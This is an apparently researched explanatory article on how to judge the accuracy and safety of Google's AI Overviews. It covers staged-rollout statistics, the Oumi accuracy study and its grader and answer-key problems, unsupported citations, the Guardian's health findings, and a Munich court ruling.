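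$$R=\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

Because $q$ is unknown, Bishop and colleagues use the value that makes $R$ smallest. This worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency, since a very common fault would almost certainly have appeared already and a very rare one probably won't appear in the next stage.

The middle column of the table gives the paper's values of $P$ needed to be 95% confident in the next stage. The last column applies the same formula to a company that starts with $P$ at 82%.

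| Next stage's traffic, compared with all traffic so far | $P$ needed for 95% confidence | Confidence if $P$ is 82% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 82% | 95% |
| 5 times as much | 92% | 89% |
| 10 times as much | 93% | 87% |
| 100 times as much | 95% | 83% |

A clean first stage supports modest expansion. A company that was 82% sure beforehand can then be 95% sure of getting through a second stage of the same size. But going from a week at 1% to a week at 100% is a hundredfold increase, and a clean first week raises the company's confidence in getting through the second only from 82% to 83%. To be 95% sure of the second week, it would have had to be about 95% sure before the rollout began.

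Smaller steps let the evidence grow in proportion to the risk. If $P$ is 92%, each stage can have five times as much traffic as all the earlier ones combined, so the company could spend a week each at 1%, 5% and 30% before releasing the product to everyone. If $P$ is 82%, each stage can have only as much traffic as all the earlier ones combined. The weekly shares would then be 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, with full release in the ninth week.

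The 95% figure applies to each step separately, assuming the earlier steps had no failures. At the start, the chance of completing the whole rollout without a failure may be little better than 82%. Small steps help because a fault will probably appear while few people are using the product.

A company could also add the same number of users every day. Cumulative traffic then grows with the square of time, so the 95% confidence extends for only $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times as long as the rollout has already lasted. With $k=5$, ten days without a failure justify about two more weeks of growth.

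The hardest condition for a chat assistant or search engine to meet is a substantial chance of never failing. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for some simple safety mechanisms but not, in general, for complex systems that use machine learning. They also consider a failure rate so low that any failure is very unlikely during the period in question. Keeping the chance of any failure to 1% over a week of Google's full traffic requires a rate of about one failure in 10 trillion queries. Nobody could be 82% sure that false answers in general are that rare, though it might be believable for one narrow kind of failure that ordinary code blocks.

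The company must also notice every failure. If it relies on user reports and only one affected user in 1,000 submits one, a day without reports at 1% of traffic provides only as much evidence as checking 137,000 queries and finding no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be high enough to cause 300,000 failures a day at full volume.

Finally, the product and the mix of queries must stay the same from one stage to the next. A trial with volunteers is therefore weaker evidence about the general public than the table suggests. In the winter-to-summer driving example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 200 failure-free summer scenarios gave 84.4% confidence, and adding 1,000 winter scenarios raised it only to 89.9%. That calculation assumed summer was probably no more dangerous than winter. A company has less reason to make a similar assumption about a public release,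 which can attract people who are trying to make the product fail.

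## What a measured accuracy rate means

The best-known accuracy figure for AI Overviews comes from Oumi, an AI company that tested Google Search at the request of the New York Times. Oumi asked thousands of factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports 85% accuracy in the first round and 91% in the second. Between the rounds, Google upgraded the model behind its most complex answers from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

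Google replied that the study had "serious holes". The disagreement is about the questions, the reference answers and the grader, not the sample size. With 4,326 searches in each round, the 95% margin of error on the 91% figure is about 0.9 percentage points, so a bigger test of the same kind would have given nearly the same number.

### How Oumi ran the test

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the procedure:

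1. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions with known answers, and typed each one into Google with an automated browser. If no AI Overview appeared, the software tried again several times.
2. Other software read the text of the Overview from a screenshot and downloaded the passages it cited.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the Overview with the benchmark's answer and judged whether it was correct.
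4. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim in the Overview.

The Times describes both rounds as covering 4,326 searches, but Webb's breakdown of the 91% covers only 1,609. Oumi analysed an Overview only if all its citations pointed to specific passages that the software could find. Of those 1,609 Overviews, 137 gave a wrong answer. The smaller sample widens the margin of error to 1.4 points, which hardly matters. The selection matters more if Overviews with traceable citations are unusually accurate or inaccurate, but we can't tell from the breakdown whether they are.

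The direct comparison of the two models is much smaller, covering the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable results from both rounds. Accuracy on those questions rose from 89% to 94%, or about eight more correct answers. The newer model was almost certainly better on these questions if eight answers improved and none got worse, but the difference could easily be chance if 14 improved and six got worse.

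GPT-5 checked only whether the Overview answered the question correctly, so an Overview that gave the right date and then added two false details would have counted as accurate.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) estimate that the SimpleQA benchmark itself has an error rate of around 3%. They had two people answer every question independently and kept only those where the answers matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. After excluding that person's mistakes and the grader's, the team found real problems with 2.8% of them. Some were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance between cities was by road or by air. Others had two correct answers, or reputable sources that disagreed.

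A 3% error rate in the answer key is small for a model that gets 40% of the questions right, but large for a product that gets 91% right. If every Overview on a faulty question was correct but marked wrong, the true failure rate was about 6% instead of 9%. If every one of them repeated the key's mistake and was marked right, the true rate was about 12%.

Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more problems with the SimpleQA benchmark than OpenAI had, and in *SimpleQA Verified* they cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Many of the deleted questions were near-duplicates, including some of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Near-duplicates make Oumi's margin of error too small, because a system that misreads the page for one of them will probably misread similar pages.

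When Haas and colleagues compared sources for the 1,218 questions that remained after these and other cuts, they removed another 145, or 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because they had already favoured questions that several leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong reference answer tends to survive that selection, since models that answer it correctly are marked wrong.

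Webb's defence is that Gemini models' scores on the two versions of the benchmark differ by at most about three points. The scores are close partly because two changes to the benchmark had opposite effects, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing bad questions and accepting approximate numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then dropped the easiest remaining questions, which lowered it to 55.6.

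Haas and colleagues also report near-perfect scores on the cleaned questions when models can use search tools. If AI Overviews were as good as those models, most of the 9% error rate Oumi measured would come from mistakes in the answer key. But a search engine has to answer billions of queries quickly and cheaply, so it may use a weaker model. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, published in The Decoder, suggests Google was probably using a less capable version of Gemini 3 at the time.

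Some of the failures were certainly real. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

### The AI grader

In a statement quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026), Google also objected that the study "uses one AI to grade another" and named HallOumi as the possible source of error. According to Webb, however, HallOumi judged only whether the citations supported the claims, and the accuracy figure came from GPT-5, which was given the reference answer.

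Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than checking a fact from scratch. When Wei and colleagues read 300 answers graded by an earlier OpenAI model, they disagreed with only two of its grades. But those answers came from chat models, and AI Overviews can be longer and less direct. Haas and colleagues found that this grader became inconsistent when an answer hedged, added information or gave an approximate number. It marked an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers as wrong because the reference answer was 8,282.

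A grader can make two kinds of mistake, and they have very different effects on the result. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the share of answers the grader flags is

$$r = \text{sens}\cdot p + (1-\text{spec})(1-p).$$

The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which its inventors published in 1978:

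$$p = \frac{r + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders. The table applies it to Oumi's two results, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True failure rate if the grader flags 15% | True failure rate if the grader flags 9% |
|---|---|---|
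| 100% | 15% | 9% |
| 99% | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| 95% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| 91% | 7.3% | 0% |

A grader that is right 95% of the time can roughly double the apparent failure rate. Suppose 44 of 1,000 answers are failures. The grader flags 42 of them, along with 48 of the 956 good answers, so more than half of the 90 flagged answers are false alarms. If a grader that is right 91% of the time flagged 90 of 1,000 answers, all 90 could be false alarms.

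Lee and colleagues show that this holds generally. An imperfect grader tends to make a system look worse than it is when most answers are correct, because it has many good answers to flag by mistake, and better than it is when most answers are wrong. Google's objection is therefore right about the direction of the error, but how much it matters depends on the grader's specificity. If GPT-5 agreed with people as often as the grader that Wei and colleagues checked, the correction would be less than one point.

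Oumi's published checks don't settle this. Webb writes that people checked a small sample of each grader's judgements and that Oumi used the results to put a range on its estimates. The post doesn't give the range or the correctness grader's error rate, but it does give error rates for HallOumi, from a sample of 25 accurate Overviews.

A sample of 100 good answers is too small for a useful correction. If people check those answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged five, the corrected failure rate of 4.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the true rate could be anything from practically zero to 9%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,000 good answers. The grader's sensitivity matters far less here because there are so few failures for it to miss. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small human-checked sample of both good and bad answers, then putting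 most of the remaining effort into whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

Comparing two models adds another difficulty, because the grader may not be equally reliable on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that estimating a grader's error rates once and applying them to several models can seriously distort the results if the grader is weak, because the correction then divides by a small number. In the table, the corrected failure rate falls from 11.1% to 4.4% with a 95% grader. If the grader's specificity was only 92% on the older model's answers, that model's failure rate was 8.0%, and about half of the apparent improvement disappears.

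### Graders and rare failures

The failures that pre-release tests usually miss are so rare that the grader's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose one answer in a million is a failure, and an excellent grader wrongly flags one in every 1,000 good answers. In a million answers, it will flag about 1,000 good ones and, on average, at most one bad one. The measured failure rate will be about 0.1%, a thousand times the true rate.

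The Rogan–Gladen correction is impractical here because it subtracts a false alarm rate of about 0.001 from a flag rate of about 0.001001, so both rates must be known extremely precisely. Estimating the true failure rate even to within 50% would require people to check about 15 billion good answers to measure the grader's false alarm rate.

In a staged rollout, a company might have people review only the answers that the grader flags and discard the false alarms, which takes far less work. But this misses the failures that the grader passed, so the resulting count is a minimum unless someone measures the grader's sensitivity separately. That measurement requires a collection of known failures, and testers may have very few examples of a kind that occurs once in a million answers.

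### Questions people don't ask

Google's third objection is that SimpleQA "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". SimpleQA is a curated test set, so its failure rate is an average over a different mix of queries from the one users send. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the point was "somewhat valid".

SimpleQA is deliberately hard, because it includes only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong. Those models were answering from memory, and questions that are hard to answer from memory can be easy with a search engine. About 80% of the questions have Wikipedia among their sources, and a typical one asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The Decoder's conclusion that the failure rate on these questions will be higher than usual therefore may not hold for a product that uses search.

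In other ways SimpleQA is easier than real searching. Each question has a single, unchanging answer that was known by the end of 2023. Real users ask about this morning's news, symptoms with several possible causes, and things that no reliable page discusses. The Times article opens with a data analyst in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but a newspaper headline about it appeared directly below. SimpleQA could not have included that question, and it would not have included the one about eating rocks.

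Full questions like SimpleQA's are a substantial part of the searches that produce AI Overviews. Only 7.6% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected were phrased as questions, but Google shows AI Overviews much more often for questions, so they made up 36% of the searches where one appeared. The accuracy of AI Overviews depends on those searches, so SimpleQA's question format is less of a problem than the 7.6% figure suggests.

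On balance, Google is right that the 91% can't be read as the accuracy of AI Overviews in normal use, but the real figure could be higher or lower. Selecting hard questions pushes the measured accuracy down, while leaving out news, advice and ambiguous queries probably pushes it up. Nobody outside Google knows which effect is bigger.

Google could measure the accuracy of its AI Overviews by grading a random sample of its own traffic. In its May 2024 explanation, *AI Overviews*, the company said its tests had found them about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it had long shown above search results, but it did not say how accurate the snippets were. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, pointed out to Ortiz that Google had disputed Oumi's figure without publishing comprehensive, independently verified data of its own.

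Several reports quoted Google's finding that Gemini 3 gives incorrect information 28% of the time. That figure is for the model without the search engine, so it isn't an error rate for AI Overviews. The Decoder asks whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, a comparison Oumi's study didn't make.

### Errors per hour

The Times combined the accuracy figure with Google's traffic and concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. If $N$ is the number of searches, $d$ the share that show an AI Overview, and $p$ the failure rate of those Overviews, the number of wrong answers is

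$$N \times d \times p.$$

Five trillion searches a year is 571 million an hour. The table shows wrong answers per hour for several values of the other two numbers.

| Failure rate | Overview on 13.7% of searches | Overview on half of searches | Overview on every search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (9% corrected for a 95% grader) | 3.4 million | 13 million | 25 million |
| 9% (February 2026) | 7 million | 26 million | 51 million |
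| 15% (October 2025) | 12 million | 43 million | 86 million |

Most of the variation in the press estimates comes from the display rate, the share of searches that show an Overview. The Times article doesn't give this rate, but at a failure rate of 9%, even 20 million errors an hour would require an Overview on 39% of searches. TechSpot printed 57 million an hour, which matches a failure rate rounded up to 10% and an Overview on every search. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) uses an explicitly assumed display rate of 50%, which gives 225 billion errors a year, or about 26 million an hour.

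Other reports used different time units. Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica article that puts errors at tens of millions per day. The article also mentions hundreds of thousands of errors a minute, which would be at least 288 million a day, so "day" is probably a slip for "hour". Search Engine Land wrote that there could be millions of wrong answers a day and, a few lines later, tens of millions an hour. Popular Science's *Study* used 4 trillion searches a year. Its headline, "millions of wrong answers every hour", is safer than most because it holds for every combination in the table.

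The display rate of 13.7% is uncertain. It comes from 55,393 trending searches that Xu and colleagues made from a single location in the United States in March and April 2026, and just over half of them were about sport. Counting repeated searches once raises the rate to 16.0%. The rate was 3.4% for two-word searches and 58.1% for searches of six words or more, so a different mix of searches could produce a very different average. People's everyday searches may well include fewer searches about sport and more questions than trending searches do.

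The calculation also takes a failure rate from one set of searches and applies it to another. To get the right count, $p$ has to be the failure rate on searches where Google shows users an Overview, but Oumi retried searches until an Overview appeared. If Google tends to withhold Overviews when its system has lower confidence in the answer, some of the retries may have produced answers that most users would not have seen.

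A count in the millions per hour is therefore plausible, but the evidence for tens of millions is much weaker. All these numbers describe the product in early 2026. Google has since had more searches and released newer models, including Gemini 3.5 in May.

### Unsupported claims

Xu and colleagues avoided the need for an answer key by checking instead whether the pages that an AI Overview cites support what it says. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

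| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 (one page said 2023) |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages described a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
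| Not in any cited page | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, which is close to Oumi's 9%, but the two numbers measure different things. A claim that no cited page mentions can still be true. AXS may well have sold Coachella tickets, for example, but the reader can't confirm that by following the links.

Some of the 11.0% comes from how the researchers collected the pages. They did not download pages from social media and video sites, although Overviews often cite them. If those pages supported every unsupported or contradicted claim in the Overviews that cited them, the total would fall to about 5.3%. The delay in saving pages also affected the results. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because people were asking about the weather. Google took temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the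 numbers on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them hours or days later.

A false claim also passes this test if the cited page makes the same claim, as with the advice to eat rocks. The number of unsupported claims can therefore be higher or lower than the number of false claims.

Xu and colleagues checked their grader more thoroughly than Oumi did. Two people reviewed 20 claims from each row of the table and agreed with all 60 of the unfavourable verdicts. Sampling the flagged claims directly meant they did not have to estimate the false alarm rate from a much larger number of good claims. The review of the first step, however, found that the model had left out 273 facts in 100 Overviews, about 17% of the total, so nobody tested those facts against the sources.

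The result also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. The sources did not fully support 11% of claims, but an average Overview contained 13 claims, and 58% of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of Overviews would have had one. The actual share was lower because unsupported claims were concentrated in certain Overviews, including 64 in which no claim had support.

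Oumi found much weaker support, with citations backing only 67% of claims. Part of the difference probably comes from how much text each grader saw. Oumi compared claims with the passages that Google's links highlight, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may draw on other parts of a page, or on sources it does not show.

The press made one of Oumi's results look more solid than it was. The Times reported that 37% of correct answers were "ungrounded" with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3, meaning that the linked pages did not fully support them. In Webb's breakdown, those percentages cover only the 158 questions that the two rounds had in common, and they are shares of all the Overviews, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The rise is still unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small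 sample. The larger set of 1,609 confirms that more than half of the correct Gemini 3 answers (57%) contained at least one unsupported claim.

### Right once or right every time

Google can answer a question correctly and then answer the same question incorrectly seconds later, according to the Times. An accuracy of 91% on one try per question could therefore come from a product that always gets the same 9% of questions wrong, or from one that gets each question wrong 9% of the time.

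If $f(q)$ is the chance that the product fails on query $q$, its accuracy on a single try is the average of $1-f(q)$. The chance that it answers a randomly chosen query correctly $k$ times in a row is

$$\sum_q P(q)\,\bigl(1-f(q)\bigr)^k.$$

With five tries, the first product still scores 91%, but the second scores 62%. Both are expected to give the same number of wrong answers a day, so the hourly counts don't change.

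Real models are probably somewhere between the two. When Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI models the same questions 100 times, the more often a model gave its most common answer to a question, the more likely that answer was to be correct. A model can score very high on single tries and still answer many questions unreliably. A model with a 3% chance of failing on each question would get 97% right on any one try, but it would get about 14% of the questions wrong at least once in five tries.

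A model could give the same answer to one wording of a question a hundred times and a different answer when an irrelevant detail changes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) calls consistency across repeated tries sampling stability, and consistency across rewordings perturbation stability. It compares them to two checks that psychologists make on a questionnaire: whether a person gives the same answers on another day, and whether two versions of the questionnaire agree.

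The difference between the two imaginary products matters most when a company tries to fix a product's failures. Suppose testers collect the questions that went wrong, change the model and ask only those questions again. If the product always fails on the same questions, any improvement is probably due to the change. If it fails at random, it will get about 91% of them right even if the change did nothing. About the same number of questions that it got right the first time would now fail if the testers asked them again. To avoid mistaking random variation for progress, the testers would have to include those questions too, and ask every question several times before and after the change.

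## Whether "the vast majority are accurate" is evidence of safety

Google has answered several controversies over AI Overviews by saying that most of the overviews are good. In May 2024, after the rocks and glue answers, it told 9to5Google that the "vast majority" provided "high quality information". In January 2026 it told the Guardian that the vast majority were "factual and helpful", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) quotes Google as saying that same month that the vast majority "provide accurate information". By June, after a German court had held Google liable for false answers, Google had changed the phrase to "overwhelming majority" in a statement to The Decoder, quoted in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*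 (2026).

These are *aggregate quality claims*, meaning statements about the average or majority of answers. They may well be true, but they are vague. An accurate answer can be unhelpful, "high quality" could mean almost anything, and none of the statements includes a number. Both 91%, the accuracy Oumi measured, and 99.999% are vast majorities, but a product with 91% accuracy makes 9,000 times as many errors. The version Gizmodo quotes also mentions Google's investment in health topics just before "the vast majority", so it is unclear whether the claim is about health answers or all answers.

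### The Guardian's health investigation

The January statements were replies to a Guardian investigation. Its reporters ran health searches and showed the resulting AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

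People who asked about the normal range for liver blood tests got many numbers with little context and no allowance for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Some of the ranges differed substantially from accepted medical guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). Experts feared that someone with serious liver disease would decide from these numbers that their results were normal and put off seeing a doctor.

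Google objected that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. It also told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed them and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Even if that is true, it doesn't fully answer the complaint about the liver tests, because a range can be correct for many adults and still mislead the person reading it.

On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI Overviews for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) pointed out that the removals applied only to specific flagged phrases, and that slightly reworded versions could still produce an Overview. Google had therefore blocked two queries but not the whole class of failures they belonged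 to. The removals may have been a stopgap, since Google also said it works on broad improvements when Overviews miss context.

The Guardian's investigation can prove that faulty answers occur, but it can't show how common they are, because the reporters chose the searches. Its examples and Google's claim that the vast majority of answers are accurate could therefore both be correct.

### From accuracy to safety

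Google's statements describe AI Overviews as accurate, not as safe. But the company made them in reply to complaints about dangerous answers, so many readers will take them as reassurance about safety. That reading depends on an argument like this:

1. Most answers are accurate.
2. The queries Google tested represent the ones people really ask.
3. Errors are all about equally harmful.
4. Errors are spread evenly over topics and users.
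5. Therefore the product is safe.

To see what accuracy contributes, let $h(q)$ be the average harm done by a failure on query $q$. The expected harm per answer is then

$$H=\sum_q P(q)\,f(q)\,h(q)=p\,\bar h,$$

where $p$ is the failure rate and $\bar h$ is the average harm of the failures that actually happen. An accuracy figure tells us about $p$ but nothing about $\bar h$. Even if we knew both, we would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable, so the conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises.

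### Whether the tested queries are the real ones

Google often replies to examples of bad answers by saying that the searches were unusual. In May 2024 it called many of them "uncommon queries", and in April 2026 it said much the same about manipulated AI Overviews. Lily Ray of the marketing agency Amsive had said that anyone can become known as a world expert by writing a blog post claiming to be one, and the journalist Thomas Germain tried this with a post about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. Google told the New York Times, in the article reprinted by The Star, that its protections block "the overwhelming majority of spam" and that most of the examples were searches "people wouldn't actually do".

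Uncommon queries together make up a large share of traffic, so failures can be common even if every query that causes one is rare. A high average accuracy is also less reassuring when someone is trying to cause a failure. If a filter blocks 99% of spam pages and a spammer publishes 100, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Some of the worst examples came from ordinary searches. A patient who has just received liver test results might well ask for the normal range. In the German case, Google's autocomplete had suggested the search that led to the false answer.

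### Errors that do unequal harm

A wrong founding date for a Colombian town and bad dietary advice for a cancer patient each count as one error. If a product makes fewer errors but more of them are dangerous, it can be more accurate but less safe. The table shows two imaginary products.

| Per million answers | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 98% |
| Minor errors | 9,900 | 19,990 |
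| Errors likely to cause serious harm | 100 | 10 |

If a serious error is $w$ times as bad as a minor one, product B does less harm whenever

$$19{,}990+10w<9{,}900+100w,$$

which means whenever $w$ is above about 112. Few people would say that 112 wrong founding dates are worse than one answer that keeps a patient from getting treatment.

A safety measure can even lower a product's average accuracy. Suppose 10% of its answers are about health, and 99% of those and 95% of the rest are accurate. Overall accuracy is 95.4%. If the company stops giving health answers, accuracy falls to 95%, although the product no longer gives anyone false medical information. Users are safer if what they read instead is at least as good. A team that had to maximise average accuracy would have a reason to keep the health answers.

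Weighting errors by severity requires someone to choose the weights, and people will disagree about them. A company can avoid much of this problem by publishing separate counts for minor and serious errors. Serious errors are harder to count because they are rarer. A random sample of 10,000 answers from product A would contain about 100 errors, but on average only one would be serious.

### Weak spots that an average hides

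Suppose a product is 99.9% accurate overall but only 80% accurate on one topic that makes up 0.1% of its traffic.

| | The weak topic | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per million | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrong answers per million queries | 200 | 800 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 99.92% |

The weak topic accounts for a thousandth of the traffic but a fifth of the errors, so someone who asks about it is about 250 times as likely to get a wrong answer as someone who asks about anything else. Yet fixing the topic completely would raise overall accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.92%. If every answer on the topic were wrong, overall accuracy would still be 99.82%.

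In general, if a topic has a share $s$ of the traffic and the product's overall failure rate is $p$, the failure rate on that topic can be as high as

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{s}\right).$$

A product with 99.9% accuracy could be wrong every time on any one topic that makes up 0.1% or less of its traffic. With 91% accuracy, that topic could make up as much as 9%.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such a topic. Among 10,000 answers, about ten would be on the weak topic, and two of those would be wrong, too few to stand out from the eight or so other errors. Measuring the topic's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 246 answers on that topic, which means drawing about 246,000 answers at random from all traffic. A team that already suspects the topic can sample it directly and needs only about 246 answers.

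Errors also accumulate for people who ask repeatedly about the same subject. If errors are independent, a person with a chronic illness who asks ten questions about the weak topic has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. At the product's average accuracy, the chance would be 1%.

Medical researchers have seen the same problem in image classifiers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called it "hidden stratification" in 2020. One of their examples was a system for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its score was the chance that it would rank an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.87 overall and 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. On patients without a drain, who were more likely to be undiagnosed, it scored only 0.77. The overall score was high largely because the system did well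 on patients whose doctors already knew what was wrong.

An overall figure for AI Overviews can also hide differences between topics, such as the weak support Xu and colleagues found for weather claims. Health should have its own figure because Google shows Overviews on it so often. Search Engine Journal reported that the marketing software company Ahrefs analysed 146 million results pages and found an Overview on 44.1% of medical queries, more than twice the rate for all queries. Health therefore makes up a larger share of Overviews than of searches.

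The same liver test range can be right for one user and wrong for another, so a grader who sees only the query and the answer may mark a wrong range as correct. Breaking the results down by topic wouldn't reveal these errors, since they would be concentrated among users of a particular age, sex or ethnicity.

### What people would read instead

Google's critics can also misuse numbers, by treating a large count of errors as proof that the service is unsafe. A service that answers billions of queries will make many errors even if it is extremely reliable. The count matters when deciding how much to spend on finding and repairing the damage. But to judge whether AI Overviews make search more dangerous, we have to compare them with what people would otherwise have read.

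Google made one such comparison in May 2024, when it claimed that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. In January 2026 it again called the two "on a par". Google published no accuracy figure for either feature, no sample size and no definition of accuracy with the original claim, so outsiders can't check it or tell whether it holds for health queries.

Some independent evidence is in Google's favour. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those in the first-page results beside them. But a summary of a reliable page can add something that the page doesn't contain. A snippet is much less likely to do this because it is an extract from one page, although it can repeat the page's mistakes or leave out its context.

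Even if the two features are equally accurate on average, replacing one with the other could greatly change who gets wrong answers. Suppose clinicians compare them on 10,000 health searches and find that each fails on 100. If both fail on the same 100, replacing snippets with Overviews changes little. If they fail on different searches, the change helps 100 people and misleads another 100. Reporting the two groups separately, with the severity of each error, would show whether the replacement did more good than harm.

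Google could try this on the liver test queries. After it removed the Overviews for them, people saw short excerpts from ordinary search results instead. Clinicians could compare those excerpts with the old summaries to judge whether the removal had made people better informed.

### Figures that tell people more

Google's figure of less than one policy violation in 7 million unique queries is much more informative than "the vast majority". It gives a number, a unit and a kind of failure, so outsiders can work out roughly what it implies and what it leaves out. But it counts each unique query once, so it doesn't reflect how many people saw each answer. Google also didn't explain how it looked for violations, or whether a liver test range with missing context would count as one.

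Since 2021, YouTube, which Google owns, has published a better figure, the *violative view rate*, which is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube estimates the rate by having reviewers check a sample. For the last quarter of 2020 it was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. Because the rate is based on views, widely watched videos count for more. The range shows the uncertainty from sampling, and regular publication lets outsiders follow the trend. However, YouTube both writes the rules and judges the videos, and the overall rate gives a mild violation as much weight as a dangerous one.

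In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users Gizmodo gives for that period. OpenAI also found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05% of messages. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measured them could change the results considerably.

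These percentages describe users' conversations, not ChatGPT's failures, but they show how little average quality can reveal about the people most at risk. If ChatGPT replied badly to all of those messages and well to all others, 99.95% of its replies would still be good. If it failed 1% of the 1.2 million people, it would fail 12,000 people a week. Estimating the real number also requires the failure rate in those conversations.

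The examples in this section suggest what a useful claim should include.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A misleading liver range passes as "not inaccurate" |
| The unit counted | A bad answer that 10,000 people saw counts once |
| How the company chose the sample | Nobody can tell whether it represents real use |
| The range of uncertainty | A clean test of 1,000 answers looks like proof of perfection |
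| How severe the failures were | Product A looks safer than product B |
| Results for important topics and groups of users | A topic that is wrong every time disappears in the average |
| The date and version | An old result seems to cover a new model |

Here is an invented example of such a claim. In March 2026, a company drew 20,000 AI answers at random from all the health answers it had shown to users in Britain. Clinicians judged that 60 of them, or 0.30% (95% interval 0.23% to 0.39%), could lead a reader to delay or refuse necessary care. Among the 1,000 answers about test results, 12 were such failures, or 1.2% (95% interval about 0.6% to 2.1%). The company would also have to name the model version and report how often two clinicians disagreed.

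This statement is only slightly longer than Google's, and a health charity could act on it. In November 2026 Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and others in asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information. They also want proper monitoring of how this information affects patient safety and health inequalities, which would require separate results for different groups of users.

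### The German ruling

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making false statements about a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to the publisher's name. In January, the AI Overview for that search said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It associated the publisher with unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

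The publisher's lawyers emailed Google a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar answer. By the time of the hearing in April, new Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

The court never mentioned the average accuracy of AI Overviews. It examined ten statements about the publishing house one at a time and banned eight, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It declined to ban one of the remaining two because the publisher hadn't shown it was false, and the other because it didn't appear in either Overview.

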